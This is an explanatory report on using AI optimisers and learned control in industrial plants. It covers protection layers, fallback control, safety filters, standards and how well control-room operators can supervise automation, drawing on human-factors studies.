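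Missing line data contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the two governments' joint investigation, the state estimator at MISO, the Midwest's grid coordinator, couldn't produce a usable result because it had the wrong status for a line that was out. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. Wrong data on a second line then caused further problems, and the program returned to full automatic operation only about two minutes before the main collapse began. The estimator didn't control the grid, but its failure left MISO's staff without a warning.

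Some parts of grid operation run in closed loop. Automatic generation control sends new output targets to selected power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady. In US power markets, an optimiser typically recalculates the cheapest safe outputs every five minutes, and in some markets a dispatcher approves the result before it is sent to the power stations. People still make most decisions about switching power lines on or off.

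### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear reactors have long used automatic control and shutdown systems, but with fixed logic that engineers can analyse in advance. Software that learns is harder to approve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI sets out levels of autonomy, from software that assists a person's decision, through machine decisions under human supervision, to machine decisions with no human involvement. A twin that predicts when a pump will need repair belongs near the bottom of this scale, while one that moved control rods by itself would be at the top.

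In joint principles published in 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators asked developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. They also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to calculate the probability that such a system will fail. This makes it difficult to include learned control in a reactor's safety case, the argument that the plant is safe enough to run. US rules have also long allowed only licensed staff to operate a reactor's controls. Regulators are open to twins for monitoring and maintenance, but unsupervised control of a reactor by learned software remains a distant prospect.

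### Cooling systems

Operators of large buildings and data centres adopted learned control sooner. Google began in 2016 with recommendations that staff entered by hand. By 2018, its software was sending cooling set-points directly to data centres every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against safety limits.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at Google and DeepMind applied the method at two commercial sites with the equipment maker Trane. In live trials, energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The main difficulties included learning from existing records, keeping within constraints and measuring the savings fairly as weather and demand changed.

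Meta later trained a policy on a simulator of its data centres, an approach closer to the twins in chemical plants. In 2024 it reported that a pilot had cut supply fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Fans account for only part of a cooling system's energy, so the 20% isn't comparable with the savings in the 2022 trials.

### How far each sector goes

| Sector | What runs in closed loop | Time for a person to step in | Likely result of a bad set-point |
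|---|---|---|---|
| Oil wells | Lift gas, pumps and chokes at some companies | Often hours to days | Lost output, damaged pump |
| Chemical and gas plants | Conventional optimisers widely, learned policies on a few units | Minutes to hours | Off-specification product, at worst a fire or toxic release |
| Power stations | Combustion and turbine tuning | Seconds to minutes | Wasted fuel, higher emissions, a shutdown |
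| Grids | Frequency control and much of dispatch | Seconds to minutes | Overloaded lines, at worst a blackout |
| Nuclear reactors | Conventional automatic control | Varies, with automatic shutdown for fast events | At worst a release of radiation |
| Cooling | Temperatures, pumps and fans | Usually minutes | Wasted energy, overheated equipment |

Grid frequency and turbine flames change too fast for a person to approve each correction, so those loops had to run without human approval. An engineer could easily approve each change to a single gas-lifted well in time, but a few engineers can't repeatedly adjust 1,300 wells by hand, so the pressure to automate comes from the number of wells.

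Oil companies close the loop on hundreds of wells despite having some of the poorest flow data of any sector in the table, because a mistake on one well usually does little harm and they can reverse it. In the two-well example, swapping the responses reduced output by 40 barrels a day. Poor data matter more when wells share equipment. In the Bakken, a change at one well could stop its neighbours for days, and ExxonMobil left the decision to engineers.

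Closed-loop control is possible even where the worst accident would be severe, as chemical plants show, but independent protection then matters more. A nuclear company also has to convince a regulator before its first trial, while a building owner can try a new cooling policy on a few mild days and switch it off if it does badly. Grids fall between the two. Their automatic controls are old and well understood, but EU law classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk.

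## Limits, fallback control and independent safety systems

ENEOS never relied on its AI as the only safety barrier, and the barriers around an optimiser have to work even when the optimiser is wrong. Suppose the optimiser sets a steam target for the methanol column that is far too high. Vapour forms faster than the condenser can turn it back into liquid, and the pressure rises. If nothing intervenes, the column could rupture and release flammable methanol. Several barriers guard against this, the first being a few lines of software and the last a spring-loaded valve.

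### Range and rate limits

The clamps that cap the steam set-point at 10.6 tonnes an hour stop gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. They do not stop a value that is usually safe but dangerous under current conditions. For example, the column may cope with 10.5 tonnes an hour in winter but not in summer, when the condenser's cooling water is warmer.

Simple output limits can restrict an AI controller so much that it merely mimics the limiter, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards also published as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A conditional limit, such as one that cuts the steam set-point whenever the column pressure passes 1.3 bar, is more flexible but depends on the pressure transmitter.

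### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check compares the optimiser's data and requests with other evidence, and rejects a set-point if they conflict. Checking each signal separately can miss an unusual combination. Let z₁ and z₂ be the steam and reflux flows, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be their correlation. The distance of a reading from normal operation is d, where

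d² = (z₁² − 2ρ·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.95, a reading in which both flows are two standard deviations above their means gives d = 2.0, which is unremarkable. If steam is two standard deviations above its mean and reflux is two below, d is 12.6, although each flow is no further from its mean than before.

These checks miss errors that are consistent with one another. If the pressure transmitter reads low, a twin that fits its other parameters to that reading may still look consistent. A neural network's own confidence cannot reliably replace outside evidence. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, with wrong but confident outputs.

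### Fallback control

Fallback control takes over when the heartbeat signal stops, the data are too old, a plausibility check keeps failing or a control-room operator switches the optimiser off. CISA also recommends setting performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.

The simplest fallback holds the last set-point. That works if the optimiser has crashed, but not if the last set-point is the problem. In that case, the control system needs a stored, conservative set-point or a partial shutdown. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system therefore cuts the burner to a minimum flame, which protects the tubes and avoids a slow restart.

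The switch to fallback control has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the column pressure is rising by 0.02 bar a minute and will keep rising at that rate for five minutes after the steam is cut. To keep the pressure below 1.5 bar, the fallback has to cut the steam before it reaches 1.4 bar.

The fallback controller also has to take over without a jolt. An idle PID controller can keep accumulating error while the optimiser runs the valve. If its integral term adds 1% of valve opening per minute for each tonne an hour of error, an error of 0.4 tonnes an hour adds up to 24% in an hour, and the valve would jump by that much at the handover. Resetting the integral term, as when a loop goes from manual to automatic, prevents this. The fallback then starts from the current flow and moves gradually to its own target, say from 10.6 to 10.0 tonnes an hour over 60 minutes. If the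 pressure is already close to a limit, a fast cut in flow is safer than a gradual one. Engineers usually require a delay or a person's approval before the optimiser resumes, so that control doesn't keep switching between the two.

A fallback that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and engineers test every T years, a fault lasts on average for half the interval before a test reveals it. The probability that the fallback is broken when the plant needs it is therefore roughly

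λ·T/2.

If the fallback controller develops hidden faults at a rate of λ = 0.1 per year, the average probability that it fails when needed is about 0.1 with a test every two years and 0.0125 with a test every three months. The test should run the plant on the fallback for a while, because checking only the switch wouldn't reveal bad tuning. Engineers may have tuned the fallback years ago for operating conditions that the optimiser has since changed. Liveline's PID controller runs in parallel with its learned policy, which makes some faults easier to spot.

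No fallback helps if a wrong set-point looks normal and nothing triggers the switch.

### Alarms and operator action

An alarm sounds when a measurement passes a set value, here 1.5 bar, and a control-room operator then has to find the cause and act. The operator can use information that no program receives, such as a phone call from a colleague in the field. But the alarm is useless if its transmitter reads too low or the pressure rises faster than anyone can respond.

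Risk analysts typically assume that a person's response to a critical alarm fails one time in ten. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, report that most companies they deal with test their instruments but have no programme for testing these responses. They also allow an analyst to count the same shift team as a safeguard only once in a scenario. HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that independence is hard to demonstrate when the same person both controls the process and protects it.

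### The safety instrumented system

The column's SIS has its own pressure transmitter. At 1.8 bar, a dedicated safety computer closes a steam valve that the DCS doesn't use. But an SIS responds only to hazards its designers foresaw, and only when a measurement reaches the trip value.

IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, rates each safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. The safety integrity level (SIL) expresses the PFD in bands:

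| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The same testing formula gives a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2, for a function with 0.01 hidden dangerous faults a year and an annual test. If staff forget to remove a maintenance bypass and leave the function off for one week a year, the PFD rises by 7/365 = 0.019 to 0.024, which is only SIL 1. Bridges and colleagues complain that the standard calculation covers only the instruments and omits such errors, as well as mistakes in calibrating several sensors. They think the omission can make a SIL 1 function look like SIL 3.

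Ordinary control layers get much less credit. Kenexis explains that IEC 61511 allows a protection layer in the normal control system to reduce risk by a factor of at most ten. Only one such layer may count if the control system also caused the problem, but two may count if the cause lies elsewhere and the layers are independent enough. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the two layers can share the central processor but need separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves.

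These rules matter for an optimiser because the clamps, plausibility checks, fallback and alarms usually all run in the DCS. An analyst who cautiously treats the optimiser as part of the control system can credit these four barriers together with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. A standby DCS controller doesn't raise this limit, because it takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed.

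### Relief devices

A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, here at 2.5 bar, and lets vapour out to a flare or another safe place. It needs no sensor, software or electricity. It doesn't protect against hazards that don't raise the pressure, such as a tank overflowing. It can also be too small if the company raises production beyond the flow the valve's designers assumed.

Maintenance crews often need hand-operated block valves next to a relief valve so that they can remove it, but a closed block valve disables the relief valve. Bridges and colleagues cite studies in which relief valves failed 0.1–2% of the time, while crews left a block valve closed 1–4% of the time, despite a tag meant to keep it open. A committee writing industry guidance therefore set the probability of failure on demand (PFD) at 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary tagged block valves, instead of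 the usual 0.01, until the site improves the arrangement or proves by audit that its error rate is below 0.5%.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the yearly frequency of a dangerous event by the PFD of each independent barrier. Suppose the optimiser sends one dangerous steam set-point a year. The limits get a PFD of 0.1, standing for all the barriers in the DCS, and the SIS and the relief valve get 0.01 each:

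1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one rupture in 100,000 years.

Now suppose the set-point is wrong because the pressure transmitter reads low. The twin calculates that the column can take more steam. The conditional limit at 1.3 bar reads the same transmitter, so it doesn't act, and its credit disappears. The risk is ten times higher. A relief valve with poorly controlled block valves raises it tenfold again:

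| Case | Limits | SIS | Relief | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All barriers independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Limits share the failed transmitter | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Shared transmitter and uncertain block valves | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If the transmitter causes only a fifth of the dangerous set-points, the limits fail with an average probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the risk in the first row nearly triples instead of rising tenfold.

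Separate devices can also fail together. The same deposits might plug both the SIS transmitter's connection and the relief valve, an example that Kenexis takes from the standard. If 5% of each device's failures have such a shared cause, the probability that both fail is about

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.0006,

six times the 0.0001 that simple multiplication gives.

As Chambers describes, engineers also work backwards from a target frequency to find how reliable the SIS must be. To reach 0.00001 in the last row of the table, the SIS would need a PFD of 0.0001, a risk reduction factor of 10,000. *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers*, by the consultancy Kenexis, advises against designing safety functions even to SIL 3. It would be easier to give the limit its own transmitter and fix the block valves.

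Adding safety functions doesn't always make a plant safer. Bridges and Dowell, who helped to create LOPA, find that companies tend to overestimate risk and buy safety functions they don't need. These cause unnecessary shutdowns, and every restart brings its own risks. LOPA is accurate only to about a factor of ten, and for an optimiser the least certain number is the figure it starts from, which is how many dangerous set-points occur per year.

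### Running closer to the limits

An optimiser can raise the risk even when every set-point it sends looks acceptable, because normal variation trips the safety instrumented system (SIS) more often as the plant moves closer to a limit.

In the earlier reactor example, suppose the SIS trips at 360 K and the temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 K. Assume one independent, normally distributed reading an hour. At an average of 350 K, the trip is five standard deviations away, and the reactor would reach it about once in 400 years. At 354 K, the trip is three standard deviations away, and the reactor would reach it about 12 times a year. Real disturbances produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, so trips at 350 K would be more frequent than this estimate, but raising the average temperature would still make them more likely.

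IEC 61511 treats the SIS as working in high-demand mode when it faces more than one demand a year. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD then no longer gives the correct rate of unprotected events. For example, an SIS with 0.02 hidden failures a year and an annual test has a PFD of 0.01. At twelve demands a year, the multiplication gives 0.12 unprotected events a year, which is more than the number of SIS failures. The true figure is just under 0.02, because almost every failure is followed by a demand before the next test. That is still hundreds of times the risk at 350 K. An overestimated demand rate can also put a function in high-demand mode on paper. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* cautions that adding up many control-system causes can give an unrealistically high rate.

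Better control can justify a smaller margin. If the optimiser or the MPC layer beneath it reduces the standard deviation to 1.2 K, an average of 354 K is again five standard deviations from the trip. The company should therefore show that the variation has fallen before it moves the average, and count alarms and trips before and after the move. Those counts may be incomplete. According to Bridges and colleagues, companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but they actually report about two.

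### Damage inside every limit

Corrosion can destroy equipment without triggering any of these barriers. Suppose a vessel wall is 12 mm thick, must stay above 8 mm and loses 0.2 mm a year. At that rate it will last 20 years, so inspectors plan to return in ten. The optimiser then raises the vessel's temperature slightly to increase profit, and corrosion speeds up to 0.5 mm a year. Every temperature and pressure stays within its limits, but the wall reaches 8 mm after eight years and is down to 7 mm by the time the inspectors return.

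This also weakens the last barrier. Manufacturers test a sound vessel with water at 130–150% of its relief pressure, and Bridges and colleagues wouldn't expect it to burst below 300–400% of its maximum working pressure. They write that without proper inspection and maintenance, a vessel's response to excess pressure is unknown. A badly thinned vessel might fail before the relief valve opens.

Engineers can give the optimiser a damage budget, for example by requiring that

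Σ c(T_t)·Δt ≤ 0.25 mm a year,

where c(T) is the estimated corrosion rate at temperature T. The estimate comes from another model that can be wrong, so staff still need to measure the wall. They should also review the inspection date whenever the optimiser settles in a new operating region. Rate limits have a similar gap: they restrict the size of each move but not the number of moves, and thousands of small ones can wear out a valve.

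### Runtime safety filters

A learned policy may need a more flexible safeguard than a fixed clamp. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes safety filters, programs that check each proposed action and change it only if it could lead to a violation. Checking only the present state isn't enough, because a reactor can be below its temperature limit but already heating too fast to be kept below it.

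One kind uses a barrier function, which measures the remaining margin. For a reactor with a limit of 355 K, let b = 355 − T. The filter might require that

b_next ≥ 0.7·b,

so that no step uses up more than 30% of the margin. At 345 K the margin is 10 K, and the temperature may rise by 3 K. If the model predicts a rise of 10 K for each extra tonne an hour of feed, and the policy requests 0.5 tonnes, the filter sends 0.3. At the next step the margin is 7 K and the permitted rise is 2.1 K. In the model, the reactor approaches the limit without crossing it.

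A predictive filter allows an action if it can use the model to find a sequence of later moves that leads to a region where a simple controller is known to be safe. Otherwise it changes the action just enough to meet that condition. Shielding simulates a fixed backup policy and switches to it if the proposed action would leave the backup unable to keep the plant safe. Reachability analysis calculates all the safe states in advance, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ combinations to check.

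The filter's guarantees depend on its model. If the reactor's cooling is failing and each extra tonne really adds 40 K, the filter's 0.3 tonnes raises the temperature by 12 K, to 357 K. Robust versions guarantee safety only for disturbances up to a chosen size. A filter that uses the same twin and sensors as the optimiser can make the same mistake, and in a LOPA it would at best share the factor of ten credited to ordinary control. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning (2026)* removes the explicit model by learning the filter itself, and derives conditions under which the learned filter is provably safe. It tests the filter on benchmark tasks and leaves uncertain plants and real equipment to future work.

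Testing a policy before it goes live can reduce the filter's workload. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) searches a simulator for the combinations of sensor noise, delay and drift at which a policy starts to fail. It then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains, in which case conventional control runs the plant. On a papermaking twin and the Tennessee Eastman process, it reached a decision on 88.6% of policies, and 4.4% of those it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. Its statistical guarantee covers only the mix of conditions that engineers specify, which was 70% normal and 30% stressful in these tests.

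### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 gives guidance without setting requirements. It classifies AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the system but can affect the safety function indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the demand on the safety system. At level D, engineers have separated it sufficiently that it has no effect on the safety function. A closed-loop optimiser fits level C, even if it has no connection to the SIS. TR 5469's example scheme allows learning during operation only at level D, which would rule out online fine-tuning for such an optimiser.

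A second scale describes how well engineers can verify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, and for class III no adequate methods were known when the report came out. A deep neural network is probably in class II or III.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Belliardi's *IEC TC 65* (2026) listed all three as in progress in May 2026. The examples are in part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, whose comment period closed on 11 April. The general standard behind IEC 61511 is also being revised, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of its third edition.

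Until the new documents are finished, AI in manufacturing has to meet the existing standards. According to Belliardi, this is difficult because engineers can't easily quantify the risk of a system whose output may vary for the same input. They may also be unable to reproduce an incident, or to repair one component without retraining the whole model. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

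In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, thinks that anyone defending the use of AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but suggests that they might one day have to explain why they didn't use it. The new specification will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of part 1 by the German standards body DIN. These requirements may matter sooner for plants that already run an AI optimiser.

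## What control-room operators can supervise

An alarm protects the plant only if someone responds to it correctly. An optimiser can make that less likely because it leaves the control-room operator with little to do on an ordinary day, so an operator who has to step in may not have run the column by hand for months. How much people can contribute also depends on whether they see the optimiser's decision before it reaches the plant, while it takes effect or the next morning.

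### Approving, watching and reviewing

To approve a new steam set-point for the methanol column, a control-room operator needs to see the proposed value next to the current one, the reason for the change, and how close the predicted purity and pressure come to their limits. They also need time to compare this with what the column is doing, and the authority to refuse.

The first limit on what operators can supervise is time. Staff at Yokkaichi adjusted their valves about every 15 minutes, and an optimiser that proposes changes at that rate makes 96 proposals a day. Checking them takes 3.2 hours at two minutes each. Ten such loops would create 20 minutes of checking every 15 minutes, or 32 hours a day, which is too much for one operator position even if it is staffed around the clock. Cutting each check to 30 seconds would reduce the total to eight hours a day, but operators would barely have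 time to read the numbers.

The software could instead refer only unusual changes to a person. If it refers 5% of the 960 daily proposals, checking them takes 1.6 hours a day. How well this protects the plant depends on the rule for selecting changes to refer. A rule based on size would let through a long series of small changes in the wrong direction.

Operator approval still suits decisions that are infrequent or hard to reverse. The Dutch grid company TenneT uses an AI tool called GridOptions to suggest ways of relieving overloaded lines. Koster (2025) describes it in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* as an assistant that leaves the decision to the dispatcher. But dispatchers have to divide their attention between its suggestions and the many other tools they already use.

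Whoever supervises a closed loop has to notice when the optimiser's moves are going wrong. They need to see which loops the optimiser controls, where it is moving the process, whether a clamp is limiting its moves and what fallback control will do. They must also be able to stop the optimiser without asking permission.

The time an operator has to respond to an alarm depends on the process. In the column, the alarm sounds at 1.5 bar and the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips at 1.8 bar. If the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a minute, the trip comes 15 minutes after the alarm. If the pressure keeps rising for five minutes after someone cuts the steam, the control-room operator has ten minutes to find the cause and act. With the same five-minute delay, nobody can prevent the shutdown if the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, because the trip comes three minutes after the alarm.

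Reviewing decisions afterwards can't prevent the first mistake, but it suits slow losses such as wasted steam or faster corrosion. The reviewer needs a record of the data the optimiser used, the set-point it requested, any change a clamp made, the model version and the plant's response. Random checks are weak. If 10 of the day's 960 decisions were bad and an engineer checks 48 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

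1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

It makes more sense for the reviewer to start with the decisions where a clamp acted or the plant didn't respond as predicted. The reviewer also needs the authority to tighten limits, restore an earlier model or take the optimiser out of service.

MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an AVEVA-sponsored article, describes people spending less time approving routine actions and more time defining acceptable limits. The work of setting limits doesn't grow with the number of actions the AI takes, but it requires more expertise, because the person has to foresee when a limit will be wrong. AVEVA's chief product officer still expects AI to work mostly in advisory mode for the foreseeable future.

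### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators are left to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and both are difficult for someone who no longer runs the process.

Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log doesn't ensure that staff pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

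A computer can also weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. People can only judge whether the results look acceptable, but the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". If people must follow the details, she argued, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

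Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. One who is out of practice may make it oscillate, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections caused the swings. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the column example, the person taking over has ten minutes, and the controllers may already have hidden the fault by compensating for it.

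She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the staff switched the process to manual. Her last irony is that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene. Her paper draws on earlier studies and contains no experiment, so its claims needed testing.

### Awareness when automation fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about the state of the system and coped worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the experiments used professionals in realistic settings.

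In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran such a test with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the support software kept working, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation itself goes wrong. They add that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop.

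The nuclear result is mildly reassuring about cases where a valve sticks while the optimiser works correctly. When the twin is wrong, the laboratory experiments are the closer comparison, and their results are a cause for concern.

In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) lists failures in which automation works as designed but hides a fault, pursues its goal without detecting that equipment has failed, or blocks an action the crew needs to take. His institute in Halden, Norway, planned to test people one at a time in simulator experiments on such cases.

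### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). It can make someone follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the system didn't flag. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report.

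The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. A screen that lets operators accept a set-point with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it would create the same problem.

Expertise reduces the bias, but not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work, and stronger when paid online participants judged things they had no stake in. But *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy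 of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and US military cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rates vary too much between tasks to predict the rates for a control room. A plant could measure its own rates by counting the good set-points that staff reject as well as the bad ones they accept. The acceptance rate alone is misleading, because if 2% of set-points are wrong, someone who approves everything will be right 98% of the time.

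### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most relevant recent experiments, which used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The researchers divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

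Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, a pressure controller failed at a storage tank, and in the second, the tank's nitrogen supply failed. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes.

The AI group recovered from both tank faults much faster than the group that had everything except the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. But the AI didn't significantly reduce the error rate in any of the three cases. It helped least during the alarm flood, the hardest case, where its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms.

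Sorting the alarms by priority did reduce errors during the flood, but that result is less certain (p = 0.034). Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed 47 participants on the same simulator and found that the AI lowered perceived workload and raised situational awareness. The faults in these experiments were in the plant, so neither analysis shows what people would do if the AI gave them wrong advice.

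### Displays, alarms, authority and practice

A display can show the optimiser's limits, its predicted course and its confidence. Model predictive control (MPC) already calculates a predicted path, so showing it takes little extra work. A learned policy needs extra analysis. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) examined a policy for air compressors that used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, and found that system pressure and demand forecasts influenced the policy most. Such analysis helps engineers check a policy before handover, but it may not help an operator judge a single move in two minutes.

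Tests of displays that show what automation is doing have given mixed results. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed experiments on one prominent design model, mostly in military settings. Performance improved in only some of the experiments, and the effects on awareness were small or absent. They still argue that hiding automation is dangerous, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers deliberately hid the operation of a flight-control function from the pilots.

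Showing operators how confident the system is looks more promising. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists checked pills with an AI. When they could see how uncertain it was, their trust depended more on the current case and less on earlier ones. For an optimiser, the display would have to show the uncertainty in how the plant will respond to each move, not just how well the twin fits today's data.

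The formaldehyde experiment offers some support for sorting alarms by priority. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* recommends visually linking critical alarms to the relevant part of the system, based on observations of staff in training scenarios. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* tested alarms that people acknowledge by looking at them. The acknowledgement method affected users' ratings of the system's usability, which is weaker evidence than fewer missed alarms would be.

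The evidence that operators need clear authority to stop the optimiser comes more from experience than from experiments. ENEOS staff were able to switch the AI off, but still phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to. A written rule letting anyone on shift stop the optimiser without justifying it first would remove that delay. The rule should also specify who may restart it.

Bainbridge recommended using simulators to practise general problem-solving, since unforeseen faults can't be simulated. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one. A plant's digital twin could be used as the simulator, but if it responds wrongly to extra steam, staff will learn to expect the same wrong result that the optimiser relies on.

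She also proposed, without testing it, that people run the process by hand briefly in every shift. If the AI uses 40% less steam than manual control, as Yokogawa reported for Yokkaichi, half an hour of manual control in each 12-hour shift would reduce the average saving only to about 38%. The manual periods would also provide fresh data for checking that saving. Staff should skip them when the plant is upset or close to a limit.

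### Familiar policies and lost gains

Companies can make a policy easier to supervise by training it to act much as people do. Liveline rewards its policies for staying close to past practice, and staff at one factory overrode 23% of policies trained without that reward. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that people can stop accepting even a policy that performs well if it behaves very differently from the rules they know.

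Experiments in air traffic control partly support this. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) found that 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, and responded faster, when it matched their own way of solving a conflict between aircraft. But TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that the controllers also rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own earlier solutions. They mistakenly believed that the solutions came from automation, according to Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainees showed a similar preference for matching advice, but it wasn't statistically significant.

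Critics object that a policy that copies people gives up the gains that justified it. The size of the loss depends on the strength of the penalty. Take the earlier reactor, which earns 10u − u² at feed rate u, and suppose staff have always run it at u = 4, where it earns 24. The best rate is 5, where it earns 25. A policy with a penalty for departing from practice maximises

10u − u² − w·(u − 4)².

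With w = 1, the policy chooses 4.5 and earns 24.75, which is three-quarters of the possible gain for half the change. With w = 3, it chooses 4.25 and gets only 44% of the gain. Once staff are used to 4.5, engineers can centre the penalty there, and with w = 1 the policy then moves to 4.75. This gradual approach fails when reaching a better operating point requires several changes at once and every point in between is worse. It can also move a plant towards a limit in steps that each look familiar, so staff should compare each new position with the limits as well as with the previous position.

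A second objection is that familiar moves train people to approve without checking. The evidence is indirect. In the mammogram experiment, the AI's first ten suggestions were always right, to establish its credibility, and readers then followed many wrong ones. But every reader had the same reliable start, so the experiment can't show how much that start contributed to their errors.

A moderate penalty is defensible at handover, when staff have little other evidence about the policy. It becomes harder to defend as results accumulate, especially if nobody checks whether staff still reject bad moves.

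### Less experienced staff

TwinThread claims that its software helps less experienced people run a production line well. Its sponsored post on itotinsider describes a closed-loop quality system at Hill's Pet Food that kept performance on target while the staff's average experience fell by half. The post gives no figures for performance or experience, does not compare the line with similar ones, and does not describe how new staff handled a failure.

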